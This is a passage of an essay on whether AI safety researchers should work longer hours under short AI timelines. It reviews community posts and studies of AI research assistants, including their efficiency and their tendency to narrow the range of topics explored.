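Whether working longer hours produces more in total depends on the time horizon. If every hour is equally useful, someone who works 60 hours a week has to last 14 months to match two years of a colleague's 35-hour weeks, and almost six years to match ten. Salamon agreed that long hours could produce more if one known engineering project decided everything and a person mattered to it for only a year or two, but thought neither was true. A person who just clears the hiring bar also adds only the difference between them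 and the next candidate. Salamon had made a similar bet in 2009, expecting to need only five or perhaps ten years of hard work before becoming a negligible part of the field, but still didn't feel negligible 13 years later.

Forecasts have changed since Salamon wrote that AI was probably more than five years away. Under the first principle, a researcher who accepts the shortest forecasts from November 2026 can justify much more short-term sacrifice than in 2022. Under the second, that sacrifice is still unwise unless the researcher also knows what to do. Working late for a month may make sense for someone running a specified safety test before a model's release, but probably not for someone looking for a new theory of alignment.

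Two other commenters asked for a better argument. Rob Bensinger worried that posts like this push people towards a calmer life without indicating where the right balance is, when some readers need to hear that they could do more. The commenter steven0461 asked how an hour spent on Egyptology or motorcycle repair could help more than another hour on AI risk. Salamon's principles don't resolve that question. The incubation experiments don't either, because their breaks usually take no time away from work, whereas a hobby may take several hours a week.

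### A date for reconsidering

Valentine's *Consider chilling out in 2028* (2025) proposed a fixed date for checking whether the urgency had been justified. Valentine argued that if the situation in 2028 felt basically the same as in mid-2025, the community should pause and seriously reconsider its focus on doom. Valentine compared this to a stop-loss order, an instruction to sell an investment if its price falls to a set level. In Valentine's analogy, fear makes sense in a burning house, but in a house sinking slowly over decades it only leaves the people inside exhausted as well as trapped.

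Valentine also suspected that some of the fear came from old emotional pain that people had attached to a real problem. This would explain why AI always seemed to be about to arrive. But Valentine admitted that this idea would be hard to disprove, and offered no measurements to support it.

Critics objected mainly to the date. One said that most people they knew with reasonably short timelines thought AI was most likely to arrive between 2032 and 2037, so an uneventful 2028 would hardly be evidence against their view. Another thought the advice was backwards, because people should save their strength now and work hardest near the end. A third thought effort was more valuable in 2025, while governments and the public were still undecided. Valentine accepted the point about the date but still asked what evidence could distinguish a worsening situation from a habit of describing it as worse.

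Forecasts that turned out wrong in a consistent direction would be some evidence. Valentine expected people to discover by 2028 that timelines were a little longer than they had thought. By November 2026, the AI Futures Project's forecasts had instead become much shorter over the year, which is hard to explain as a habit of postponing the same deadline. A fixed review is still useful, but each person should choose a date that suits their own forecast. A researcher whose median forecast is 2034 would learn little from an uneventful 2028, while one who was confident of 2027 would learn a lot.

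### Effort and judgement

In *A simple argument for trying less hard*, Elias Schmied (2026) argues that people who work on AI safety should, other things being equal, try less hard, for reasons that don't depend on burnout. They can't be sure whether they are helping or harming. Their research might, for example, speed up AI development or give companies a false sense of security. They therefore need good judgement, but working extremely hard makes people more inclined to justify what they are doing and leaves them less time to question it.

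A small improvement in judgement can matter a great deal when a project is almost as likely to do harm as good. Suppose a project has a 51% chance of doing good and a 49% chance of doing equal harm. Its expected value is 2% of the value of a certain success. If an afternoon's reflection leads to a version with a 52% chance of doing good, the expected value doubles to 4%, as much as the researcher would gain by doing twice the work. If the first version already had a 90% chance of doing good, one more percentage point would add only 2.5% to its value. Schmied quotes Holden Karnofsky, who works on AI safety, as saying he thinks the odds are often worse than 51 to 49.

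Schmied doesn't give enough evidence for the claim that effort distorts judgement. The diary study supports it indirectly, since employees overrated their creativity on high-pressure days. But feeling short of time isn't the same as trying hard. A commenter also pointed out that a researcher who tries hard can put that effort into checking, and suggested that the real danger is rushing in a direction chosen beforehand.

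Another commenter argued that a group can reason well even if its members don't, just as a court can judge well after hearing two one-sided lawyers. Schmied replied that researchers get no direct feedback about their effect on the distant future, so nothing forces bad ideas out. The commenter also pointed out that doing less isn't neutral, because a person who holds back is also responsible for what follows. Schmied agreed, and doesn't claim to know whether people should try less hard, all things considered. Schmied's argument is a better reason to stop and review a research direction than to work on it slowly.

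### Cheaper tests

Most of these arguments assume that an exploratory project has a fixed length. AI research assistants can shorten such projects, and by the break-even calculation, a shorter project becomes worthwhile over a shorter horizon.

In *TasteVal* (2026), Jaffe and Sherburn measured how well AI models design experiments and learn from the results. They used eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as choosing training data for a language model. Each model or human expert decided which experiments to run, and the same AI coding agent carried them all out. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing time on one chip. At least two of the 24 experts tried each problem, and the researchers compared the models with the best human attempt.

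The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as that attempt (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it could reach the same score in less than half the computing time. An average AI attempt cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert, so a laboratory could buy about 32 AI attempts for the price of one by an expert.

If the same speed-up applied to a whole six-month test, the test would take 2.6 months, and the break-even horizon would fall from 21 months to about nine. At the ends of the interval, the horizon would be 18 months or five. With a nine-month horizon, a researcher with a year left could try a direction that would previously have taken too long. This estimate is optimistic, because reading, obtaining data and discussing results with colleagues may not speed up as much as the experiments do.

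Jaffe and Sherburn also found that the efficiency of the best models had doubled about every three months since December 2025. Suppose this continued and applied to a project that would take 24 months with today's assistant. A researcher who started now and kept switching to the newest model would finish in about eight months. Someone who waited six months and then used one model throughout would finish 12 months from now. Rapid progress would therefore be a reason to start some slow projects now, even on short timelines. But the quality of the models' final results improved much more slowly, doubling about every 15 months, so faster tests won't necessarily lead to better discoveries.

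### Questions that are easy to check

Richard Ngo feared that planning for quick results would draw researchers towards questions with quick, clear answers, and AI assistants may have a similar effect. The *TasteVal* problems all had such answers. Scoring usually took less than ten minutes, and the researchers had already chosen the problems, so the results don't show whether AI can pick a good research direction.

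Jaffe and Sherburn tested this limitation by hiding the score from two older models on four of the problems. Efficiency fell by about half for Claude Opus 5.0 and by 60% for Claude Opus 4.5. With only four problems, neither drop was statistically significant. The comparison also disadvantaged the models, because the human experts could see their own scores.

If the fall is real, AI assistance could narrow exploration even if no one is biased. Suppose two directions are equally promising and each would take six months to test without AI, but only one has answers that are easy to check. An assistant that makes work 2.3 times as efficient when answers are easy to check, and 1.15 times when they aren't, would cut the tests to 2.6 and 5.2 months. The tests would then break even with about nine and 18 months left, respectively. A researcher with a year left should test only the direction with easily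 checked answers, whereas without AI neither test would have been worthwhile.

Studies of AI in science, mostly of older tools, have found a narrower range of research topics among scientists who use it. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) examined 41.3 million papers and found that scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, but their work moved towards areas with the most data. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) puts the accompanying fall in the range of topics at 4.63% and argues that hard problems with little data go untouched. Scientists choose whether to use AI, though, and those in data-rich fields have more reason to, so the tools may not have caused all of the difference.

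AI-generated ideas show a similar pattern. In *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, Tang and Yang (2026) had five AI models generate 219,655 research ideas from sets of recent papers. The ideas were 7.5% less varied than human papers in the same areas, and they stayed closer to the papers they started from than later human work did. Four of the models were fairly small, but the most capable one, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, produced the least varied ideas, so capability alone didn't solve the problem. Newer models might do better, and *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) suggests that they could deliberately vary their assumptions and methods.

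*TasteVal* gives less reason to think AI is unusually unoriginal. None of the 540 final model submissions that the researchers labelled contained a component that was new to the literature, and neither did any of the human experts' submissions. A 40-hour limit and a visible score may lead both people and models to combine known methods.

Researchers can influence what AI explores by changing what they ask. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), AI agents chose their own questions in five runs and settled on societal and environmental problems with good public data, partly because these were feasible. In earlier runs about computer science, the same model had chosen technical topics such as document retrieval. Changing one sentence of the instructions moved it to societal problems. A researcher could also ask for directions that lack a convenient dataset, but would then need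 another way to tell whether the work was succeeding.

AI may also be able to help design early tests. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the score, both Opus 4.5 and the newer Opus 5.0 built their own tests in almost every run. Opus 4.5 mostly made its tests from its training data, and they often predicted the real score poorly. Opus 5.0 often looked for public data that matched its prediction of how the researchers would judge the work. For an alignment researcher with little time and a question that takes long to answer, designing a better early test may be the most useful first step.
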